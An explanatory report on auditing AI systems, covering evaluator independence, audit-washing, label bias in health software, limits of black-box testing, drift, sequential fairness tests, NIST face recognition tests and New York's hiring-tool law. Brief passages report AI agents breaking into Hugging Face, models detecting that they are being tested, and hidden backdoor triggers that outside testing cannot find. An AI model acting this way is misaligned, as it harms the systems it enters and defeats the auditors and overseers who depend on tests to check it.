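METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reviews Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR says its staff saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark every conclusion that depends on such material, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust. It also published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences.

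Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR cannot order changes, and a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it. Even an evaluator who takes no fee may hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

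Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated their behaviour. The investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's services, which the company provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. There is no sign that this affected the findings, but few non-profits could have paid for the services themselves, and a company that disliked an investigation could refuse to provide them free.

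Both arrangements concern safety much more than group disparities. The evaluators mostly study whether models could help with serious attacks, deceive their users or escape control. Someone with this kind of access could also investigate why a model favours some job applicants over others, which black-box tests have not established, but a university researcher would still need a separate agreement to do so.

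### Standards for auditors

AI auditors have fewer standards to follow than financial auditors, who work to detailed accounting rules and can lose their licence for ignoring them. Most of the standards for AI auditors concern how an organisation manages AI rather than how its systems treat people.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the main international standard for AI auditors. It applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how companies should manage their AI systems. Certifiers must be impartial, employ people who understand AI and allow enough time for each audit. A national accreditation body can check that they meet these requirements, which would address part of BSA's complaint about untested auditors. For its register, California will ask auditors to list any accreditations they hold.

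A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has procedures for assessing risks and assigning responsibility. The certifier does not have to test the company's hiring tool on a balanced set of résumés, and the standard does not set a maximum disparity between groups. Equally competent certifiers should reach similar conclusions about a company's procedures, but auditors measuring bias in the same tool could disagree because they chose different groups, cues and thresholds.

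### False reassurance from weak audits

Suppose that 20 of 100 hiring tools have a serious disparity. A weak audit detects six of the 20 and wrongly flags none of the others. It passes 94 tools, of which 14, or about 15 percent, have the disparity. A better audit that detects 18 of the 20 passes 82 tools, of which two, or about 2 percent, have it. Without an audit, a buyer who knows nothing about the tools has a 20 percent chance of choosing a bad one, so a pass from the weak audit should hardly change the buyer's mind. If the buyer takes it as proof of fairness and stops checking, applicants may be worse off than with no audit.

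The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls the deliberate or careless use of such results "audit-washing". Its clearest example is the outside assessments of privacy programmes that companies often have to commission after settling cases with the US Federal Trade Commission. Google's suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against several of its services. These assessments compare a company's practices with its own goals. Auditing an AI developer against a safety framework it wrote itself has the same weakness.

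Even an honest audit can mislead people if its scope is narrow. The audit that pymetrics funded covered how the company trained its models. Employers could easily have taken the good result to mean that the models also met the four-fifths rule when employers used them, which they did not always do.

The Transparency Coalition, which supports the new state laws, expects auditors to be careful because they have reputations to lose. It cites the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. But Andersen had approved those accounts for years while earning large consulting fees from Enron, and its reputation suffered only once Enron's finances fell apart. A biased hiring tool may never fail so publicly, because rejected applicants seldom learn how other people scored. An auditor that missed the bias could therefore keep its reputation and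 clients.

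## Problems that comparing groups does not reveal

An independent auditor with balanced test data and correct arithmetic can still pass a harmful system. Comparing groups shows whether a system's results differ between them, but not whether the system works or how people use its output.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool did not use race. It automatically put forward patients with scores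 in the top 3 percent and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors for consideration.

Comparing selection rates would not have revealed a problem for Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those the software put forward automatically. That is about 4.5 percent of Black patients and 2.8 percent of White patients, an impact ratio of 0.63 for White patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule might have concluded that the software disadvantaged White patients.

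But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. The researchers simulated a fairer choice by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

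The problem was the label, the outcome that the software had learned to predict. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs in the following year. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker people usually cost more. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Software that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

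A check of the software's accuracy against the cost label would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The check could not have exposed the software's faulty measure of need because it would also have used cost to measure need.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label.

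| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3 percent of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3 percent | Black share of its top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonably good at finding patients who are ill or expensive to treat, and a developer could defend using any of the labels. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group is nearly twice as large with one label as with another.

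The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the true gap could be larger than the study found. The programme also might not help the sickest patients most. Finding out who benefits would require a trial that assigned places at random.

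The same mistake can occur wherever the outcome of interest is hard to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects whom the police watch, and that some hiring software predicts managers' ratings. The models at pymetrics learned to recognise people who resembled an employer's current staff, but those people may not be the ones who would do the job best. Webster cites a study of age discrimination in hiring by Sariola and colleagues. Some classifiers in the study looked unbiased on the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained when the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

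To find this kind of failure, an auditor needs to know which label the developer used in training. The auditor also needs a separate measure of what the system is supposed to achieve, such as laboratory results for a tool meant to find sick people.

### Equal treatment by a system that does not work

A fraud detector that flags 10 percent of claims at random has a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 90 percent in every group. It would pass a comparison of error rates between groups even though it is useless for detecting fraud.

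Webster's test with mismatched résumés found a similar weakness in one chatbot, and a further experiment helped to explain it. In that experiment, Webster submitted two résumés for a finance director's job, both from service workers with no finance experience. One was well written, and the other was full of financial terms that made no sense in context, as in a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. The fast version of Grok scored the well-written résumé 15 out of 100 and the jargon-filled one 92. The slower version of LeChat scored them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

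Some systems are arbitrary, giving the same person different results for no good reason. When Webster repeatedly submitted an identical, underqualified résumé to the slower version of Gemini, the standard deviation of the scores was almost 30 percent of their average. The model still ranked résumés consistently, so an employer who interviewed only the top few applicants might not notice. If the employer used a fixed pass mark, chance could decide who passed. Webster also cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict applicants' personalities. The products' results varied with details such as the résumé's file format. If every group used the same mix of formats, no disparity between groups would appear. An arbitrary rejection also does more harm when many employers use the same product.

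Repeating tests and including obviously unsuitable candidates will expose only the worst cases. To learn whether high scorers do better work, an employer has to track the performance of the people it hires. Because of the selective labels problem, it also needs to interview some randomly chosen low-scoring applicants, without telling the interviewers their scores. A live pilot can also expose a weak system. In Amsterdam's pilot, the fraud model performed worse than it had in internal tests.

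### What people do with recommendations

Many systems only advise a person, who makes the final decision. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, so its impact ratio is 1.0. The recruiter accepts all 50 recommended White applicants and five whom the tool rejected, but only 40 of the recommended Black applicants. The final selection rates are 55 and 40 percent, a ratio of 0.73. An audit of the tool alone would not detect this disparity. A recruiter could also correct a biased tool, which is why companies often present human review as a safeguard.

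In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the hospital's doctors received information about each referred patient and decided whom to consider for the programme, but they corrected very little. The table compares the enrolled patients with two simulated groups of the same size.

| How the programme fills its places | Black share of enrolled patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
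| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest patients, as predicted by the new model, among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |

The share of Black patients among those the doctors chose did not differ from a random draw by a statistically significant amount, and the patients who enrolled were no sicker than randomly drawn patients would have been. Doctors may have considered factors missing from the data, such as whether a patient was likely to take part, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol. Even so, the review left most of the software's bias in place.

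Telling reviewers to look for bias may not help much. Webster cites an experiment in which about 60 percent of people who worked with a biased hiring algorithm failed to recognise the bias, even when the researchers explicitly prompted them to. This figure does not measure how much the algorithm changed their decisions, because someone who misses a general pattern can still disagree with individual recommendations.

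If the organisation records both the system's recommendation and the final decision in every case, an auditor can calculate the disparity between groups at each stage and see whether reviewers override the system more often for one group. To measure the system's influence on reviewers, the organisation can show the recommendations to some reviewers, chosen at random, and withhold them from others. Interviews can help explain the results, for example by revealing that reviewers must give a written justification when they disagree with the system but not when they agree.

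### Groups that nobody listed

Many audits of hiring tools compare only race and sex, partly because names can signal both, whereas a name cannot convey a disability. Webster's audit, for instance, did not examine age, disability, parental status or sexual orientation. Kusner and Loftus argue in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Responsible Data Science's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as a change of name. Experiments can therefore underestimate discrimination.

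Adding disability to the groups an audit compares may not be enough, because disabilities have little in common. Suppose 1,000 disabled applicants take a timed test on a touchscreen. Fifty of them have a condition that affects their hands, and only five of these pass. The other 950 pass at a rate of 50 percent, the same as applicants without a disability. The pass rate for disabled applicants is then 48 percent and the impact ratio is 0.96, which looks fine even though the test rejects 90 percent of applicants with the hand condition.

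Software that searches data for badly treated subgroups would not find these 50 people unless the data recorded their condition. Similarly, if a council in Wales tests its housing chatbot only in English, breaking down the results by age, sex or ethnicity will not show that the chatbot gives wrong advice in Welsh.

Comparing groups can also hide a disadvantage that arose earlier. Kusner and Loftus describe a lender that approves loans for the same percentage of disabled and non-disabled people among those who repay. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay a loan, but the lender's equal approval rates will not reflect this.

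The best way to find a missing group is to ask people who use the system or are subject to its decisions. Kusner and Loftus cite the statistician Kristian Lum, who invited people affected by bail decisions to speak at academic conferences. An auditor can also read complaints and recruit testers with a range of disabilities, who should use their own equipment. Even a few testers can be useful. If one blind applicant's screen reader cannot get past the second page of a form, the auditor has found a problem without needing a significance test.

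### Conditions that the test left out

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data includes very little snow. A customer in a snowy region could drive through snow on nearly every trip, so a good average test result is weak evidence that the car is safe for that customer.

If a share ε of test cases contains the condition that causes failures, the chance that m randomly chosen cases all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. If one test trip in 1,000 has snow, an auditor who checks 100 trips has a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 trips to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one with snow.

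Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the failure rate in actual use from random test cases. Whatever the statistical method, there is some system for which the average error is at least:

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here δ is the share of real use in which the condition occurs, and L is how much more often the system fails when it does. If the customer meets snow on 90 percent of trips and snow raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points, an auditor with 100 test trips will be off by at least 10 percentage points on average, because a car that fails in snow and one that copes well look identical on every trip without snow.

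The result assumes that the auditor picks cases at random. An auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, and a few dozen trips would reveal a 50 percent failure rate. Srivastava proves a separate limit for auditors who choose each test based on earlier results. If the inputs that cause failures follow no pattern, choosing carefully does not help. But failures without a pattern would, on average, be as rare in use as in testing, unless someone knows how to trigger them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer could build in a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of outside testing would find. For ordinary failures, the theorem is mainly a reason to learn how people use the system before testing it.

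Usage records can show which conditions are common. A live pilot can expose conditions that nobody expected. The organisation can run it without acting on the system's output, so failures harm no one. A pilot also helps with language models that recognise tests, because the cases are real.

### What black-box access can and cannot establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

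| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Show that a failure or disparity exists in the cases tested |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to train it further | Search for rare failures, and study what information the model represents |
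| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Trace a problem to a decision that the developer made |

One argument against relying on black-box access is that a system can receive far more inputs than anyone can test. Without further assumptions, a finite number of tests can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of and on keeping those inputs from the developer. Auditors with only black-box access cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. They also cannot rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning, as Karvonen and Marks found.

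White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. If an auditor could show that the model's internal activity does not distinguish users who call themselves conservative from those who call themselves liberal, it would be hard for the model to treat them differently. But the methods are imperfect, and an auditor who finds no such distinction may have missed it.

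Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with the health care software because they knew the training label and had the patients' medical records. White-box access alone would not have exposed it. An auditor could have learned from the weights how the software calculated a score, but not that Black patients received less care for the same illnesses.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Developers can train very different models with the same data and procedure, so documents about training do not establish how the finished system behaves. Tests of the finished system measure the behavior that users will encounter. Auditors can also reuse the same tests after the developer changes the design, and the developer does not have to reveal trade secrets.

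Cen and Alur overstate their case when they say that the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A model may detect that it is being tested, and a company could give auditors a different version from the one its customers use. Their basic argument is still sound, and the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists did not discover until 2019 that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the ranking formula could have questioned the weighting much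 earlier.

Recent research has made black-box tests more efficient but has not removed these limits. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for choosing the most informative queries to a language model. The method estimated disparities in two tasks, detecting hate speech and inferring people's professions, with about a tenth as many queries as random sampling. According to the paper, such measures are only proxies for real-world harm.

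*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves lower and upper bounds on the number of queries an auditor needs to measure the largest gap among several groups. The number depends on the accuracy required and on how complicated the differences between groups could be. In the paper's experiments, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately while several different models still fitted all the answers. A company can therefore let outsiders measure a disparity without giving them enough information to copy its model. A version of the method works even if the model's owner falsifies some answers to hide a gap, as long as the chance of falsification is below one half.

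System owners hold most of the additional evidence, and whether they share it depends partly on what auditors presume. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume a system complies with the rules until they can prove otherwise, its owner benefits from disclosing as little as possible. They see this incentive in New York City's law on hiring tools, which does not specify how much past data an employer must provide. If auditors instead presumed that a system did not comply, its owner would have a reason to hand over the training labels, decision records and follow-up data that could show that it does.

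## How often to audit and what changes between audits

Even an auditor with full access tests a system only as it is on a particular day. Drift can make the results out of date within months, so an organisation has to decide when to test again and how to tell a real change from random variation.

### Why results expire

A disparity can change direction when a model's owner replaces or retrains it. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, favoured Black applicants by 0.61 percentage points, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. An employer that audited GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o-mini would have a report that was wrong about which group its model favoured.

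Scores can also jump between versions of one model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models mark 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. Average marks rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. All five version changes in the study moved the average by more than chance could explain.

Sunkavalli did not compare protected groups, but an equal shift in everyone's marks can change the disparity between them. Suppose two groups' marks follow bell curves with averages of 600 and 580 and a standard deviation of 100. With a pass mark of 600, 50 percent of one group and 42 percent of the other pass, giving an impact ratio of 0.84. If a new version marks everyone 133 points lower, 9.2 and 6.3 percent pass, and the ratio drops to 0.69.

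Changing a threshold is also a reason to repeat an audit, because it can change which group gets more false positives. In *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), the think tank ITIF reported that in face recognition results from 2019, at least six of the most accurate algorithms had more false positives for Black men than for White men at one threshold, and fewer at another.

Sometimes only the inputs change. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of job advertisements affected how models treated applicants. Some models favoured non-White candidates when the wording was inclusive, and some disadvantaged them when it referred to cultural fit. An employer could therefore create a disparity by rewriting its advertisements.

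A face search becomes more likely to return a false match as its owner adds people to the database, even if the software stays the same. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people from a certain group. If the database holds 10,000 people from that group, a search for someone else from the group has about a 1 percent chance of a false match. With 100,000 people, the chance is about 9.5 percent.

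### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

Audits on a fixed date are easy to plan, budget for and enforce. New York City's hiring law and the EU's rules for large platforms both require yearly audits. But under a yearly schedule, a fault that appears at a random time goes undiscovered for six months on average, and the system's owner knows the date in advance and can prepare the system for it.

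Auditors can instead test the system whenever something important changes, such as the model, the threshold or the country where it operates. This catches a faulty update before it has affected many people. The amount of work depends on how often the owner makes changes, which is why Yashwant and colleagues generate their test résumés automatically. This approach also misses changes that nobody made on purpose, such as a different mix of applicants.

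A company that rents a model over the internet may not know about an update, because the provider can redirect the same model name to a newer version. Sunkavalli checked for this by sending each model the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. One model failed all 12 checks because its provider had cut off access partway through.

Continuous monitoring calculates disparities from real decisions as they happen, so it can detect changes in the applicants as well as in the model. It requires staff to investigate alarms and a steady supply of group labels. It also has the weaknesses of real records, including the selective labels problem, and a small group may take years to produce enough cases.

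A small repeated check adds little work to any of these schedules. In Sunkavalli's data, marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays. Detecting a change in the gap between two groups would usually take more cases, because the auditor needs enough from each group. An employer could run a check like this every week and save the full audit for major changes and a yearly review.

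### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose a hiring tool is fair, and an auditor tests it every month on new applicants at the 5 percent significance level. Each test has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

If the auditor instead adds each month's applicants to all the earlier ones and retests the whole set, the tests share data and the risk is lower, about 20 percent after 12 tests. But it keeps rising towards 100 percent as testing continues. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes more generally that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when someone checks results repeatedly and uses them to decide when to stop.

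The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.42 percent in each of the 12 tests. This works if the auditor knows the number of tests in advance, but monitoring usually has no planned end.

### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues (2023) developed a fairness test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. It belongs to a family of methods that *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes as testing by betting, since the auditor in effect bets imaginary money that the system is unfair. A simple version works like this:

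1. The auditor starts with $1.
2. Before seeing the results for the next White applicant and the next Black applicant, the auditor stakes a fraction of the money, here 20 percent, on the White applicant doing better.
3. If only the White applicant passes, the auditor wins the stake. If only the Black applicant passes, the auditor loses it. If both pass or both fail, nothing changes.
4. The auditor repeats this with new pairs, and raises an alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

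| Pair | White applicant | Black applicant | Calculation | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | 1.00 × 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | No change | $1.20 |
| 3 | Fail | Pass | 1.20 × 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | 0.96 × 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | Pass | Fail | 1.15 × 1.2 | $1.38 |

If both groups have the same chance of passing, every bet is fair, and no strategy can make money on average. An auditor who starts with $1 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would leave the auditor with more than $1 on average. This limit, called Ville's inequality, holds even if the auditor checks the results after every pair for ten years.

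If the tool passes 50 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, it will favour the White applicant in about 35 of 100 pairs and the Black applicant in about 15. The money is then 1.2³⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or $20.78, and the auditor can raise the alarm. An ordinary test, carried out once, would have found the same pass rates significantly different with fewer than 50 pairs, so being able to check the results at any time requires more pairs.

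This version detects bias only against Black applicants. To detect bias in either direction, the auditor can run a second account that bets the opposite way, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does when testing models that read stock market charts. Two accounts double the risk of a false alarm, so the threshold for each must be $40 to keep the total risk at 5 percent.

The size of the stake also affects how long the alarm takes. If the pass rates are 50 and 45 percent, gains and losses cancel out with a 20 percent stake, and the auditor may wait indefinitely. With a 10 percent stake, the alarm takes about 1,200 pairs. The auditor can change the stake before each pair based on earlier results, and Chugg and colleagues' method does this automatically.

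Drift can also delay detection. An auditor who starts with $1 and stakes 20 percent of the account on each pair will typically have less than one cent left after 500 pairs from a fair tool that passes half of each group. If the tool then becomes biased, the auditor has to win back those losses before the alarm sounds. One solution is to open a new $1 account after each update and raise the alarm levels so that the combined risk of a false alarm stays at 5 percent. *Adaptive auditing* also mentions e-detectors, which statisticians designed to identify when a process changes.

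### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition since 1999, in what is probably the longest-running repeated audit of any kind of algorithm. It now calls the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. One part covers verification, which compares two photographs, as a passport gate does, and another covers identification, which searches a database for a matching face, as a police force might.

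Developers can submit a new algorithm to each part of NIST's face recognition tests every four months. The tests are free, according to *Face Recognition*, a talk by Grother (2026), one of the scientists who run them. In October 2026 NIST set a minimum verification accuracy for newcomers to the identification test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). NIST paused the tests in August 2025 to upgrade its computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

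For verification, NIST sets one threshold per algorithm, at which the algorithm wrongly matches three in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then calculates the rate of wrong matches between people in the same group, for 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and sex. NIST publishes the highest and lowest rates, the ratio between them, and comparisons by region, sex and age.

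Failures to match two photographs of the same person appear in a separate table, because they depend heavily on the camera and lighting. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are good.

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. For the identification test, it chose countries with little recent migration between continents and left out places such as the United States, Britain and France. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how an algorithm will perform on Black Americans or British Asians.

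The best algorithms have become much more accurate, failing to find the right person in 5 percent of searches in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reported that its new submission made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 submission in a test that matches visa and border photographs. Grother says the remaining failures mostly involve very poor photographs, injuries, children and people who have aged a great deal. One algorithm missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose database photographs were taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers.

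Large differences between demographic groups remain. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in Grother's talk wrongly matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of Ghanaian men of the same age in about one in 1,550. The headline of a September 2026 article, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026), describes the same pattern in the latest verification results.

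The gap in false positive rates between demographic groups varies greatly from one algorithm to another. In the identification test, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example of an algorithm whose rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

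Part of any such gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. An algorithm that confused both groups equally often would produce about 3.4 times as many false positives for East Asian women because there were more people to confuse them with. This difference in group size explains very little of the 200-fold gap but could explain all of the threefold one. The calculation assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons, which isn't true of some algorithms.

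These results don't automatically apply to software already in use. Grother lists old algorithms as a risk, and a police force that has not updated its software since 2018 still gets the error rates of the 2018 version.

### Fixed and fresh test sets

An auditor who uses the same cases every time can attribute a change in the results to the system. But developers can tune to a fixed set, even if nobody leaks it, by repeatedly submitting versions and choosing the one that scores best.

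Suppose a developer submits ten versions of an algorithm that all have a true error rate of 10 percent and make unrelated mistakes. On a test of 200 cases, the best of the ten will show an error rate of about 6.7 percent by luck. On 200,000 cases, the best will show about 9.9 percent. NIST's very large collections therefore protect well against lucky scores, while a company that reuses a few hundred résumés has much less protection.

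Even with a large test set, a developer can learn to do well on a particular kind of photograph, and an old set may become so easy that it no longer separates good systems from one another. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms are converging on the mature verification tests, so developers now compete more on difficult photographs and differences between groups.

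Using new cases in each audit makes it harder to tune a system to the test and can reflect changes in the population, but the new cases may be harder or easier than the old ones. If a system made errors on 8 percent of last year's cases and its successor makes errors on 6 percent of this year's, the new cases may be easier. Auditors can check this by running the old version on the new cases. If the old version also makes errors on 6 percent of them, the system has not improved.

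The old version is not always available, as Sunkavalli found when a provider withdrew a model. An auditor can prepare for this by reusing a secret core set of cases in every audit and replacing the rest. The core set allows comparison across audits. If a system improves on it but not on comparable new cases, its developer may have tuned the system to the test.

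## What audit reports contain and who can read them

An auditor can compare this year's results with last year's only if last year's auditor recorded which version of the system they tested and what data they used. Job applicants, buyers and most regulators never see the system operate, so they depend on the report even more.

### What a report should state

A reader needs to know:

- the name and version of the system, and the dates of the tests
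- the question the auditor asked, and the standard for judging the answer
- what access the auditor had
- where the test data came from, and how many cases it held for each group
- how the auditor knew which group each person belonged to, and how many people had no group label
- how the auditor calculated the disparities, including any pass mark
- the margin of error, and how many comparisons the auditor made
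- which groups, languages and conditions the auditor did not test
- who paid, and who could change the report before publication.

A vendor's statement that an independent auditor found no evidence of bias in its screening tool gives a buyer nothing to check. Suppose the audit report instead states that the auditor tested version 4.2 in March, on all 2,000 applications that one employer received for warehouse jobs last year. Race was unknown for 600 applicants. The tool passed 400 of 800 White applicants and 270 of 600 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.01. The auditor did not examine age or disability, and the vendor paid for the audit. From this report, a buyer can see that the true ratio could be as low as 0.80, that the calculation leaves out three in ten applicants, and that the result may not hold for office jobs.

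Four kinds of document contain some of this information.

| Document | What it describes | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset: who collected it, how, and whom it includes | How any particular system performs on the data |
| Model card, or the longer system card | A model: its intended uses and the developer's test results | How the model performs with a customer's own applicants and pass mark |
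| Audit card | The audit itself: who did it, with what access, methods and conflicts of interest | The detailed results, which need a separate report |
| Regulatory audit report | Whatever the law requires, such as impact ratios or an opinion on compliance | Anything the law does not require, and often confidential annexes |

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, at any stage of the process. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there. Software that looks for people who have not yet applied is exempt.

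The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same tool and only one would need an audit, because the other tells its recruiters to give interview notes equal weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

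An employer to which it does apply has three duties:

1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or register auditors, as California plans to do.
2. It must publish a summary on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group, by sex, by race and by both together. It also gives the number of people whose group is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool.
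3. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance, and state which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no limit on the disparity. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its 2023 guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, that an employer does not have to act on a bad result, although discrimination law still applies.

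Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, which they can pool from several employers, even for different types of job. Unlike the researchers who studied US tax audits, they cannot estimate anyone's race from a name or address. If there are too few real records, auditors can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

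### Reading a table of impact ratios

The city's rules include an invented example of an audit, in which a vendor supplies records from several employers. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
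| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The most useful columns are the numbers of applicants and people selected, because a reader can use them to check the rest. The ratio for Black applicants meets the four-fifths rule, but the gap of 8 percentage points between Black and White applicants has a z-score of 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is for Native American women. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, that ratio would have been 0.90.

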